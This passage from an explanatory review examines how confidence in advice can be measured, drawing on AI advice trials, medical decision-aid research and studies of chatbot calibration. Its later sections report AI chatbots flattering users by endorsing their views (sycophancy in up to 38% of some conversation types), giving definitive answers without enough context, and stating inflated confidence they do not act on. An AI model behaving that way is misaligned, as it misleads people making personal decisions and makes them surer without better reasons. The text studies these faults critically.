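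The first results, from November 2025, covered 2,302 people in the UK and one model, GPT-4o. A version from August 2026 expanded the trial to 6,474 people and added Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3 Pro. According to *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026), a Japanese summary of that version on ぱふぅ家のホームページ, 75% to 79% of people in the eight advice conditions said they had followed the advice, compared with 55.4% of the control group. People followed health advice most often and career advice least often. Even when the problem was very serious, about 64% said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

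Well-being rose immediately after the conversation in both groups. By the follow-up it had returned to its earlier level, and the people who had received advice were no better off than those who had talked about hobbies. The result was the same for all three models.

The trial doesn't show that the advice was bad, because it measured the average effect of having one conversation, and good advice for some people could have offset bad advice for others. Averaging over the whole group also dilutes the effect. If the roughly 22 extra people in every hundred who acted on advice had each gained half a point of well-being, the group average would have risen by only 0.11. Timing matters too. Levitt found no clear gain in happiness at two months but a large one at six, so a follow-up after three weeks would have missed it.

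Levitt's division can't recover the effect of following the advice either. In his experiment, both groups faced the same choice, such as quitting or staying. In the trial, "following the advice" could mean different things in different groups. Someone in the control group may have bought better running shoes, while someone in another group may have confronted their manager. The groups also talked about different things, which could affect well-being whether or not anyone acted. The researchers also blocked potentially harmful replies, which made up 0.33% of the total and would otherwise have reached 73 people.

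For calibration, the high rate of following matters more than the flat result for well-being. A forecast about a recommended option can't be neutral if about three-quarters of people follow the recommendation. These are self-reports, and more than half of the control group also said they had followed advice, so the share of people who acted because of the chatbot is probably much smaller. But its influence is clearly large enough to create, in practice, the incentive problems that decision-market theorists describe.

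The trial also varied how much personal information the model received. In Luettgau and colleagues' 2025 results, giving it the participant's personal details raised the reported rate of following its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, September 2026), a Google DeepMind study, found something different. In that study, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. One group's chatbot received a summary of an earlier survey about the participant, another's received summaries of the previous days' conversations, and a third's received no personal information.

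After the first day, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to take the advice than people in the third group, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon may feel intrusive, but this can't fully explain the difference, because the memory chatbot's memory was still empty on the first day. The researchers note that its instructions to personalise replies may account for the difference. Willingness to take advice then rose in every group, most steeply in the survey group.

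The two studies don't flatly contradict each other. Luettgau and colleagues asked people weeks later what they had done about a problem they had chosen themselves, while Akbulut and colleagues asked people that day how they felt about advice on a topic the researchers had set. Personalisation had no detectable effect on closeness, regret, or how many impossible suggestions people accepted in a separate task.

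The more worrying finding is that participants in all three groups rated the chatbot as increasingly competent and useful over the five days, although the study didn't track whether its advice had worked. By the end, they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. The chatbots gained this trust through repeated conversation, without the record of accurate predictions that earns a forecaster trust. People could therefore give more weight each day to an adviser's apparent confidence, even if that confidence was no better founded than before.

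### Who gained, and what they wanted

Suppose a much larger experiment confirmed that important changes raise happiness by exactly two points on average. Like any group comparison, it wouldn't show how many people the change helped. If everyone gained two points, an adviser judging by happiness alone could be close to 100% confident in recommending a change to a typical client. If three-quarters of people gained four points and the rest lost four, the average would be the same, but the adviser's confidence should be only 75%. Splitting participants by age or income could reveal some of this variation, but each subgroup would need thousands of people.

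Happiness may also be the wrong thing to measure. Levitt's estimate for going back to school is almost zero at six months, and the one for having a child is slightly negative, both with very wide margins of error. Even if these estimates were precise, they wouldn't show that studying or becoming a parent was a mistake. A student may accept two hard years to change careers, and many parents want children for reasons that have little to do with how happy they will be in six months. In the job example, the client cares about fulfilment and security, and a question about general happiness measures neither directly.

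Levitt's results show how much the choice of question matters. At two months, people's happiness correlated at only 0.177 with their feeling that they had made the correct decision. On less important decisions, making a change had no detectable effect on happiness, but it raised the "correct decision" score by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. People may have gained something they valued that happiness doesn't capture, they may have been defending what they had done, or the change may have altered their priorities.

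Psychologists have long argued that happiness tends to drift back to a person's usual level, and six months may be too soon to see whether the gains lasted. Levitt can't easily find out now, because the purpose of the experiment is public and he doubts that his participants would give reliable answers.

A future experiment could at least ask people before the coin toss what they hope to gain and how much each goal matters to them, then measure the results. If a participant gave fulfilment a weight of 0.7 and security 0.3, the researcher would combine their later ratings in the same proportions. Comparing people who got heads with those who got tails would then show whether changing had, on average, brought people more of what they said they wanted.

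## Clinical trials: how medicine measures choices that depend on values

For decades, medical researchers have asked patients what they want from a treatment and then checked whether the treatment they received matched. Someone with a badly worn knee can have it replaced or manage it with exercise, physiotherapy and painkillers. According to MGH Decision Sciences' *Hip and Knee Osteoarthritis Decision Quality Instrument User Guide* (2014), surgery is the option most likely to relieve the pain, but recovery usually takes two to six months and about four patients in 100 have a serious complication. Two people with equally bad knees can reasonably choose differently, so the decision is preference-sensitive.

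The usual help is a patient decision aid, which is a leaflet, video or website that describes the benefits and harms of each option and encourages patients to think about which of these matter most to them. Some aids don't recommend an option. *Values clarification in a decision aid about fertility preservation* (Garvelink, ter Kuile and colleagues, 2014) tested an aid for women deciding whether to protect their fertility before chemotherapy. The aid lists the pros and cons in order of the importance each woman gave them, but it doesn't add them up, because the designers didn't want to steer anyone.

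### Why not just see who gets better?

In *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids*, Sepucha, Borkhoff and colleagues (2013) argue against judging a medical decision by the patient's later health. Outcomes depend partly on chance, so a patient who accepts a 4% risk of a serious complication, and then has one, may still have chosen well. Judging decisions by health also assumes that everyone wants the same thing. Some patients turn down chemotherapy because avoiding severe side effects matters more to them than living somewhat longer, and a trial that measured only survival would count their choice as a mistake.

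Researchers therefore usually define a good decision as one that is informed and fits what the patient cares about. Shaffer and Hulsey (2009), in *Are patient decision aids effective?*, point out that this definition tests only whether decisions match patients' stated values. Of 35 trials in a 2003 review, seven measured health, and five of those found no difference between patients who used a decision aid and those who didn't. Shaffer and Hulsey want trials to measure both consistency with values and health.

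Health measures can test confidence about outcomes, such as a forecast that 80 in 100 patients will have less knee pain after surgery. Judging whether surgery suits a patient who dreads operations requires a measure of how well the choice fits the patient's values.

### Five common measures

| Measure | Typical question |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Which treatment is most likely to relieve the pain? |
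| Realistic expectations | Of 100 people who have a knee replaced, how many have less pain afterwards? |
| Concordance | Which treatment did you want? (Researchers compare the answer with the treatment received.) |
| Decisional conflict | Do you agree that it is clear which benefits and harms matter most to you? |
| Decision regret | Would you make the same decision again? |

The Decisional Conflict Scale has 16 statements like the one in the table. Researchers average the answers and convert them to a score from 0 to 100, where a higher score means the patient feels more uncertain, uninformed or unsupported.

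Researchers haven't applied these measures consistently. In their 2013 review of 86 trials, Sepucha and colleagues found 17 instruments for the decision-making process alone. None covered all five aspects they looked for, including feeling informed, being clear about one's values and discussing them with a clinician. The Decisional Conflict Scale was by far the most common, used in 47 trials. Fifty-nine trials used knowledge tests, and researchers had written 36 of those tests from scratch.

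Only 13 trials measured concordance. Six of them used a composite measure that generally counted patients as concordant if they knew the facts, felt clear about their values and could name a preferred option. A patient can meet all three conditions and still choose against their values.

### Matching a treatment to a patient's goals

The Hip/Knee Decision Quality Instrument, a questionnaire for people considering a joint replacement, offers two ways to measure concordance. The simpler one asks patients which treatment they wanted and checks whether they had it. The other starts from their goals. Patients rate from 0 to 10 how important it is not to be limited in what they can do (L) and to avoid surgery (A). With H equal to 1 for a hip and 0 for a knee, the predicted probability of surgery, p, comes from

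log(p / (1 − p)) = −4.25 + 0.584L − 0.229A + 0.968H

If p is above 50%, surgery counts as the treatment that matches the patient's goals. The table shows p for patients who rate "not being limited" 10 out of 10, as most do.

| Importance of avoiding surgery | Knee | Hip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 93% |
| 5 | 61% | 80% |
| 10 | 33% | 57% |

The last figure is odd because a hip patient who says avoiding surgery is extremely important, and avoids it, counts as having had the wrong treatment.

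This happens because p is how often people with similar ratings had surgery, not an estimate of which treatment is better for someone with those goals. Sepucha, Stacey and colleagues (2011), in *Decision quality instrument for treatment of hip and knee osteoarthritis*, fitted the formula to the treatments that 382 American patients had received. If surgeons had talked many reluctant hip patients into operations, the formula would have given such patients a higher p, as if surgery suited them better.

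Which side of the 50% line a patient falls on also depends on whom the researchers recruited. In this sample, 235 of the 382 patients had surgery. If the sample had included equal numbers of surgical and non-surgical patients, with each group otherwise unchanged, the knee patient in the middle row would have dropped from 61% to just under 50%, and the "matching" treatment would have switched.

Still, the ratings were related to the treatments patients said they preferred. The average p was 74% for patients who preferred surgery, 59% for those who were unsure and 40% for those who preferred other treatments. By the formula, 73% of patients had the treatment that matched their goals, though assuming that everyone wanted surgery would have given 62%. Of the matched patients, 68% would definitely make the same decision again, compared with 52% of the others. But patients rated their goals about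 a year after deciding. Someone happy with a new knee may no longer remember how much they wanted to avoid the operation, and that alone could produce a link between having a matched treatment and being satisfied.

### From two measures to one score

Many joint-replacement studies combine knowledge and the simpler kind of concordance into a single yes-or-no score. A patient scores 1 if they were well informed and had the treatment they preferred, and 0 otherwise. The knowledge test has five questions, such as how long recovery takes and how many patients have serious complications. MGH Decision Sciences' *Informed, Patient Centered Hip / Knee Replacement Surgery* (2014) sets the pass mark at 60% or higher, so three right answers are enough. *An individualized decision aid for physicians and patients for total knee replacement*, the protocol for another trial, uses the same mark. The Danish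 trial described below required more than 60%, which means four right answers. Two hospitals with identical patients could report different rates of good decisions because they used different pass marks.

A yes-or-no score is easy to understand, but it leaves out a lot of information. A patient who narrowly preferred surgery and one who was desperate for it both score 1 if they had the operation and passed the knowledge test. A patient who answered every question correctly but couldn't decide scores 0, the same as one who knew nothing and had an operation they didn't want.

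### The Danish trial

Pedersen, Lindberg-Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement*, used this score in a trial at two Danish hospitals. They randomly assigned 20 surgeons to use a decision aid or carry on as usual. The aid was a booklet with cards on the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment, simple statistics and patients' stories. Surgeons who used it had three hours of training and went through the booklet with patients during the consultation. The analysis covered 581 people with severe arthritis of the hip or knee, who answered a questionnaire a week after the consultation. The researchers checked medical records after six months to see which treatment each person had received.

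| | With the aid | Usual consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 58% | 58% |
| Received the treatment they preferred | 71% | 74% |
| Both (the main score) | 43% | 44% |
| Unsure which treatment they preferred | 15% | 13% |
| Preferred to avoid surgery, and did | 11% | 2% |
| Preferred to avoid surgery, but had it | 9% | 7% |

The main scores were almost identical with and without the aid, and consultations with it took about four minutes longer. But the margin of error ranges from 30% lower to 20% higher scores with the aid, and nobody had decided beforehand how large a difference would matter. Pedersen and colleagues therefore call the result inconclusive rather than evidence that the aid doesn't work. Danish patients typically see a specialist only after long treatment elsewhere, so many arrived wanting surgery. They also had no time to think over the booklet before talking to the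 surgeon.

In the last two rows, about half of the people in the aid group who preferred to avoid surgery avoided it, compared with roughly one in five in the other group, a difference that the main score doesn't show. These people were a small minority, and the difference could be due to chance. Surgeons also enrolled their own patients, and patients with bad knees in the aid group rated their health better from the start. Even so, when most people want the same treatment, a clinic will get a fairly good concordance score even if it ignores the few who want something else. Similarly, an adviser who tells everyone to take the job will score fairly well if most clients would prefer to take it.

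A smaller American trial, reported in *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care* (Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues, 2025), had more encouraging results. In it, 100 patients received educational material, and another 101 received the same material plus questions about their preferences and an AI system's personal forecast of how surgery would go. In the second group, 91% received the treatment they wanted, compared with 76% in the first. The second group also reported less regret six to nine months later. The researchers left out the knowledge test, partly because it focuses on surgery, so the trial can't show how many of those choices were informed.

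They also report that the AI system's forecasts of benefit had an area under the curve of 0.77, which means that if one patient benefits from surgery and another doesn't, the first has the higher forecast 77% of the time. This figure measures how well the forecasts rank patients, not how well calibrated they are. Raising every forecast by ten percentage points would leave it unchanged, provided none went above 100%, but could persuade a patient to have an operation they would otherwise refuse.

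### What 209 trials found

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, has reviewed research on decision aids since 2003. Its latest update, Stacey, Lewis and colleagues' *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), covers 209 trials with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions. The table compares people who had a decision aid with people who had usual care.

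| Measure | Effect of decision aids (95% range) | Trials | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher (10.6 to 13.2) | 107 | High |
| Accurate perception of risks | 1.94 times as likely (1.61 to 2.34) | 25 | High |
| Informed choice that fits the person's values | 1.75 times as likely (1.44 to 2.13) | 21 | Moderate |
| Feeling uninformed, out of 100 | 10.0 points lower (7.7 to 12.3) | 58 | High |
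| Feeling unclear about values, out of 100 | 7.9 points lower (6.0 to 9.7) | 55 | High |
| Regret | 1.2 points lower (3.1 lower to 0.6 higher) | 22 | High |

The evidence on knowledge and risk perception is among the strongest in this field. If 40 people in 100 would otherwise judge the risks correctly, about 78 would do so with a decision aid. An adviser who gives people clear numbers can therefore expect them to form more accurate beliefs.

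The result for values is less secure. Only a tenth of the trials contributed to it, which is why Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* reports only moderate confidence in it. The measure also requires the choice to be informed, so it can rise when only patients' knowledge improves. Suppose half of all patients are informed, and 70% of both informed and uninformed patients have the treatment that fits their values. Then 35% of all patients meet both conditions. If an aid raises the informed share to 70%, the figure rises to 49%, which is 1.4 times as high, even though the share of patients whose treatment fits their values is still 70%.

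Trials that isolate the values part find a smaller effect. In *Clarifying Values*, Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021) reviewed trials of exercises in which people rate, rank or trade off what matters to them, and found that the exercises reduced the share of choices that conflicted with people's values by four percentage points. The best results came from multicriteria decision analysis, in which people rate each consideration and a model calculates which option fits best, much as in the job example with fulfilment and security. This result is encouraging for recommendation confidence, which relies on the same calculation. But people who see the model's answer may follow it, and their choice will then agree with their ratings even if they rated carelessly.

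Garvelink and colleagues show how a values exercise can look more effective than it is. They asked healthy women to imagine having cancer and to use the fertility aid either with or without the exercise. Among women who had access to the exercise, those who used it scored 37.9 for decisional conflict, while those who skipped it scored 48.6. Yet the group with access did no better overall than the group without it (43.6 against 40.9, a difference that chance could explain). Women who already felt clearer were probably more likely to use the exercise.

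### Did the aid find the values or make them?

Concordance compares a choice with values that the patient usually states after seeing the decision aid. In *The development and utility of a multicriteria patient decision aid*, 38% of the 180 people who completed the longer version of an arthritis aid said it had changed their mind. Some may have learnt a fact that mattered to them, while others may have formed a preference as they moved the sliders, since people often form preferences as they answer questions. A concordance score would be the same in both cases.

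Suppose an aid opens with a vivid story about a botched operation, and ten patients in 100 give up on surgery as a result. Those ten tell researchers that they want to avoid surgery, and they have avoided it, so concordance is perfect. The Danish trial may have a milder version of this problem. A week after the consultation, 20% of patients in the aid group preferred to avoid surgery, compared with 10% in the other group, and the trial can't show whether the booklet informed them, nudged them or had nothing to do with the difference.

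Asking about values before people see the aid avoids this influence, but their ratings may then rest on mistaken beliefs. A patient who believes that recovery takes two years may give "avoid surgery" a 10, then lower it to 4 on learning that it takes a few months. The second rating is better informed, but only the first is independent of the aid, so it makes sense to record both and look closely at anyone whose rating changed a lot without any new fact to explain it.

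People's values seem fairly stable, at least once the decision is over. When Sepucha and colleagues repeated their 2011 questionnaire after four to six weeks, most ratings had a reliability between 0.72 and 0.81, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Ratings of how much people wanted to avoid a long recovery were less reliable, at 0.55. An adviser who bases a strong recommendation on a client's dislike of disruption might therefore want to ask about it twice.

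### When being unsure is reasonable

Pedersen and colleagues counted patients who were unsure of their preference as mismatched, as the instrument's rules require. These patients made up about half of the mismatches in both groups. Without them, concordance would have been about 84% with the aid and 85% without it.

The rule is defensible because a patient who has a major operation without being sure they want it may not have received enough help, and because leaving such people out would let a clinic improve its score by confusing them. But "I am not sure" can be the most accurate answer for someone whose reasons are balanced. The rule also rewards pressuring patients. If a surgeon told 15 unsure patients in every 100 that they obviously needed surgery, and they agreed and had it, concordance would rise by 15 percentage points without serving anyone's values better.

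Low decisional conflict can mislead in the same way. The Ottawa Hospital Research Institute, which publishes the scale, traces conflict partly to trade-offs inherent in the decision and partly to problems that help can fix, such as missing facts or unclear values. A good adviser can help with missing facts and unclear values, but can't remove the conflict caused by the trade-offs without misleading the person. *Rethinking the objectives of decision aids* (Nelson, Han and colleagues, 2007) calls reducing conflict a "conceptually untenable" goal that the field should drop. Conflict may be useful if it makes people think harder.

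People can also feel sure without knowing much. In O'Connor's *Validation of a decisional conflict scale* (1995), the correlation between decisional conflict and knowledge was −0.16, so differences in knowledge accounted for less than 3% of the variation in conflict. *Evaluation of a Decision Aid in Kidney Care Counseling for Older Adults* reports that patients' average conflict score fell from 57 to 10 after ordinary counselling, and that a decision aid brought no further improvement. The counselling may have been excellent, but a doctor who made a hard choice sound easy could have produced the same fall.

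The scale is still worth keeping, because a patient who feels uninformed probably needs more information, however close the choice is. But a single total score combines all the parts of the scale, even though the scores for information and support should improve for everyone and the uncertainty score should stay fairly high for people facing a close choice.

Regret isn't a clear measure of whether a choice was good either. The Cochrane review found that decision aids had almost no effect on regret, even though they seemed to make choices fit people's values better. Perhaps the improvement was too small to matter later, or perhaps people come to accept whatever they chose.

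### Do strong recommendations go to the right people?

Most of these trials score the choice but not the confidence behind any advice. The same materials could be used to test both. An examiner would ask people about their values before they receive advice, work out how firmly those values favour one option, and compare the result with the adviser's confidence.

In the job example, if the new job has a 60% chance of working out, taking it is better for anyone who gives fulfilment a weight above 0.5. Two advisers speak to the same three groups of clients.

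| Client's weight on fulfilment | First adviser | Second adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 95% sure: take it | 75% sure: take it |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 55% sure: take it | 75% sure: take it |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 95% sure: stay | 75% sure: stay |

The two advisers agree on which option to recommend to each client, so their concordance scores will be identical if the clients follow the advice. But only the first adviser reserves strong recommendations for people whose values clearly favor one option. The second is too hesitant with two groups and too sure with the one that most needs to hear that the choice is close. The examiner can detect this before knowing how any of the jobs turn out.

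Clients who remain unsure after careful questioning are a useful group rather than failures, because high confidence in advice to them would usually be a warning sign. The 2011 survey gives some support for treating them this way, since unsure patients' ratings fell, on average, between those of patients who wanted surgery and those of patients who didn't.

This test assumes the forecasts are accurate, so an examiner also has to compare the 60% with what happens to people who take such jobs. Similarly, a clinic has to know that 80 in 100 knee patients have less pain before it can call anyone's choice informed.

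## Observed use: how AI systems express confidence on personal questions

Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job may type a single sentence and get a firm answer, whereas patients in trials of decision aids tell researchers which benefits and harms matter to them. Records of chatbot conversations show how people ask for advice and how chatbots reply, and laboratory tests show how much a model's stated confidence affects what it does.

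### How often people ask

Estimates of how much people use AI for personal advice range from about 2% to 15%, partly because they count different things. On 29 November 2026, The New York Times reported on an internal OpenAI document that puts life advice at about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, nearly half of it about relationships and other interpersonal problems. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an employee gave the document to the newspaper and that OpenAI hasn't published the figure. WBUR (2025) reported a figure of only 1.9% for relationship advice and talk about personal feelings.

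Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that people asked what they specifically should do in their own lives, with questions such as "Should I…?", in about 38,000 of 639,000 conversations (6%) from March and April 2026. Practical advice, a much broader category that can include meal plans, makes up 28.1% of ChatGPT requests (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Surveys count people instead of conversations. In an Elon University poll cited by Newsday, 27% of Americans said they took personal, emotional or social questions to chatbots.

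Anthropic's definition is closest to advice such as "take the job". Even 6% is a lot of advice when more than a billion people use conversational AI each month.

### Asking for a verdict

In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) sorted personal questions by whether the user asks the model for a decision. They say people use a model as an oracle when they want it to supply the judgment itself. A user who asks "Should I take this job?" is asking for a decision, unlike one who asks "What should I compare before I change jobs?" The table gives examples for someone with a job offer.

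| What the person is trying to do | Oracle question | Other question |
|---|---|---|
| Understand themselves or others | Is my manager pushing me out? | What might explain my manager's behaviour? |
| Judge what is right or reasonable | Would it be selfish to leave? | How might my team see it if I left? |
| Choose what to do | Should I take the job? | What are my options? |
| Express themselves | Write to my sister and tell her I'm moving. | Make my message to my sister warmer. |

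Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the messages, choosing from nine labels. On a test sample, its labels matched one human annotator's 72% of the time and another's 74% of the time. Cheng and colleagues left out messages that only describe a situation, so they probably missed some people who wanted a verdict but didn't ask for one.

The first analysis covered about 68,000 prompts from two public collections, one from 2023–24 and one from 2026. In both, more than 90% of the personal questions about understanding or judging something were oracle questions. Among questions about what to do, about 45% were oracle questions, and the rest asked for options or likely consequences, which an adviser can give without recommending anything.

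People also ask friends blunt questions, and may not intend to defer to the answer. Cheng and colleagues therefore had 520 people discuss a decision they were unsure about with an AI model, telling some that their partner was an AI system and others that it was another participant. Oracle questions made up 20.0% of messages in the first group and 11.1% in the second. The model had different instructions when it played a human, so its replies may explain part of the gap.

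Fifty-two people donated their chat histories, which contained 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The odds that a given person's personal question was an oracle question rose by about 40% a year. Oracle questions stayed roughly flat as a share of all their messages, partly because people asked the models to write fewer personal messages for them. The number of oracle questions per person grew about 2.3-fold each year while total messages doubled, so most of the growth came from people using AI more overall. The older public collection showed no overall trend.

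### What people think they ask for

Before seeing any analysis, the donors ranked the ways they used AI, and they tended to overlook their oracle questions. When a type of oracle question was among someone's three most common uses, they left it out or ranked it near the bottom 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other types of use. Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named their most common use. Some may have understood the categories differently from how the labelling model applied them, though nearly all the donors accepted its analysis as accurate.

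Twenty-three donors said they used AI more than they would like, and 25 said they used it about the right amount. Only six leaned towards being told what to do, while 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion and 24 wanted an equal balance. They answered just after seeing how often they had asked for verdicts, which may have embarrassed some of them into sounding more independent.

People's preferences also depend on how researchers ask about them. Cheng and colleagues trained small models to leave more of the judgment to the user, and showed pairs of replies to 198 raters. Raters chose the less directive reply 46% of the time when asked which they preferred, and 53% of the time when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation. Chance could explain the 53%, but the difference between the two questions was statistically significant. Similarly, people in Lichtenstein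 and Slovic's experiments ranked bets differently when choosing between them than when pricing them. A company that trains its models on people's immediate preferences would probably get a more directive adviser than those people would choose on reflection.

### Firm answers and missing questions

In the Times story that Faisal summarises, OpenAI's model behaviour team warned that when giving relationship advice, ChatGPT could inflame a user's emotions, start analysing before it had enough context, and give definitive answers to questions that have no reliable one. The example was "Will he love me again?" This question concerns outcome confidence because it asks for a forecast, but the model has heard only one person's account of the relationship. An honest reply would have to be vague or give a wide range.

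Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research that similarly found that language models are reluctant to express uncertainty and rarely ask for clarification where a person would. When a model fills in a missing detail, any confidence it states depends on that guess. If a model assumes that the client in the job example cares most about fulfilment, its high confidence could be justified under that assumption, and its advice could still be bad for the client.

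A directive reply can avoid overconfidence by indicating how strong its recommendation is, as in "Take the job, but it's close." Cheng and colleagues label replies only by whether they supply the judgment, so their figures don't measure how often models hedge.

Developers or users can change this behaviour by telling the model what the person wants. A note saying that the user wanted to work the matter out themselves made replies less directive. In another test, models first had to choose whether the user wanted a fast answer, durable understanding or help with self-discovery. The commercial models Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a fast answer 47–58% of the time, while four smaller open models did so 0–8% of the time. All the prompts in this test had previously drawn directive replies, so the percentages may not hold for personal questions in general. But the results suggest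 that some firm answers come from a wrong guess about what the user wants.

### When the model agrees

A model can also sound confident by endorsing whatever the user already believes. Anthropic ran an automatic classifier on its sample of requests for personal guidance and found such sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026).

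The classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, spoke frankly, and kept praise in proportion to merit. Holding a position is a less reliable sign of good advice than of a good answer to a factual question, since a user's objection may reveal something about their values. Anthropic was also judging its own model, and the classifier had only the user's account of events. If a user describes a partner unfairly, the classifier may fail to detect that Claude has sided with the wrong person.

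An AI system that agrees with people can make them more certain without giving them better reasons. Cheng and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which sycophantic AI made people surer of their judgments and more extreme in their attitudes, without their noticing. After discussing a personal conflict with a sycophantic model, people were also less willing to apologise or repair the relationship.

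How much more confident should a client become when an adviser agrees with them? Suppose the client thinks there is a 60% chance that leaving is the better option. A frank adviser agrees with 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones, while an agreeable adviser agrees with 95% of good plans and 80% of bad ones.

| | Frank adviser | Agreeable adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Client's confidence after the adviser agrees | 86% | 64% |
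| Client's confidence after the adviser disagrees | 27% | 27% |

A client who mistakes the agreeable adviser for the frank one will be about 22 percentage points too confident after hearing "yes". An objection from either adviser deserves the same weight, but the agreeable one rarely objects.

People asked a balanced chatbot for fewer verdicts than a sycophantic one, but constant disagreement didn't reduce these requests. Cheng and colleagues analysed a three-week trial in which researchers randomly assigned 1,015 people to a sycophantic chatbot, one that contradicted them, or a balanced one with no fixed tendency to agree or disagree. Oracle questions, which ask for a verdict, made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic chatbot, 5.5% to the contrary one and 4.4% to the balanced one. These differences are small, and they didn't widen over time.

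### Does stated confidence guide decisions?

If an adviser says "75% sure", that number should affect whether it makes a recommendation at all. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this with factual questions. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one cost λ points, and declining to answer scored zero. With confidence c, the expected score for answering is

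c − (1 − c)λ

so a model should answer only if c is at least λ/(1 + λ). At 75% confidence, answering is worthwhile only if an error costs no more than three times what a right answer earns. If an error costs ten times as much, the model needs to be 91% sure.

Wang and colleagues told ten models the penalty, which ranged up to 100 points, and asked them to decide whether to answer and to state their confidence. The models answered almost every question, and neither their confidence nor their willingness to answer changed much as the penalty rose. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence in the decision made hardly any difference.

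The table gives results for five of the ten on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, averaged over penalties of ten or more. Scores are scaled by the size of the penalty.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions consistent with it | Actual score | Score if the formula had decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
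| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3 Next, with reasoning | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have useful confidence but don't act on it. For these questions, it is doubtful that the confidence is useful. A model that never answered would score 0, which is better than any of the ten scored, even when the formula decided whether they answered. Their expected calibration error was between 0.47 and 0.85, so the confidence figures used in the formula were very inflated. The claim that the models don't act on their confidence is well supported, since they often answered when, by their own figures, they should not have.

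All ten models date from 2025, and several are small, cheap versions. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, October 2026) cites other evaluations that found leading models imperfect but fairly coherent. It examines whether training can make small models coherent too.

The study uses 200 short cases based on public data. In one, a student has passed none of their first-year courses. The model first estimates the chance that the student will drop out. In a new conversation, it gets the same facts plus the penalty for each mistake, and must decide whether to offer support. If the penalty is 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for failing to prevent a dropout, support is worthwhile when the chance of dropping out is above about 9%. The model can go wrong by changing its estimate when only the stakes have changed, or by choosing an action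 that its own estimate doesn't justify.

When six models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families answered without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same reply. Mentioning costs also shifted their estimates by 16–24 percentage points, after allowing for random variation. Yamin and colleagues then trained each model to keep its original estimate and take the action that followed from it. In three of the larger models, written reasoning alone reduced contradictions to 5–8% of cases that presented costs in a familiar way, and adding training reduced them to less than 2%. Training worked less well when the costs came in an unfamiliar form, such as a bet instead of an insurance premium.

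In a test closer to personal advice, Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs in half of the cases with an irrelevant sentence. The right response to these cases was to give a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision. When they answered directly, untrained models identified which costs, if any, were missing in only 11–43% of cases. After training, five of the six models did so in at least 93% of cases, and the sixth in 85%. But the trained models then made worse decisions when they had all the facts. The best arrangement, which used one model to check for missing information and another to decide, got 88–99% of cases entirely right for five of the six models.

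In personal advice, the missing number is usually the weight a client gives to competing values. A client who asks "Should I take the job?" hasn't said how much fulfilment they would give up for security, so a model that says "yes" has supplied that figure. Learning to notice that the number is missing may help more than learning to apply the formula. Noticing will also be harder outside the laboratory, because clients hint at their priorities instead of stating or omitting a number.

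However, a model's estimates can be coherent without being accurate. Yamin and colleagues trained each model on its own estimates rather than on what happened to the students, so a model, like the astrologer, could pass every test and still be consistently wrong.

### Confidence tested on facts

Most calibration research on current models uses questions with known answers, and Meyer and colleagues explicitly exclude subjective advice. Some of the faults these studies find come from how a model reports confidence, not from the topic of the question, so they could also affect advice.

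Models express too much confidence in their own answers. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models an answer to a multiple-choice question, either as the model's own reply or as something the user had written. When asked for a percentage, the models were 18 points more confident on average if the answer appeared to be their own. When asked to choose from phrases ranging from "very low" to "very high", the gap was 27 points on a 100-point scale. Presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking how likely it is to be right improved calibration, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest doing this.

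That remedy could fail for advice, because a model that tends to agree with people might become more confident in "leave your partner" when the advice seems to come from the user. A researcher could compare both versions with a third that attributes the advice to a stranger.

Reported confidence also depends on how the request is worded. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers to trivia questions fixed and asked for confidence in different ways, for example by asking for the chance of being wrong instead of right. Confidence changed by 4–8 percentage points on average, and for 4–9% of answers it crossed an 80% threshold. Asking the same model again isn't a reliable way to check an answer. Of one model's nine wrong answers, four came up again in all three further attempts. A client who gets the answer "leave" from a chatbot four times out of four therefore hasn't heard four independent opinions.

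### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks the model to be calibrated and open about its confidence, and to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. It accepts reliance on Claude only if the person would endorse it on reflection. By that last standard, the 23 donors who said they used AI more than they would like are a reason for concern.

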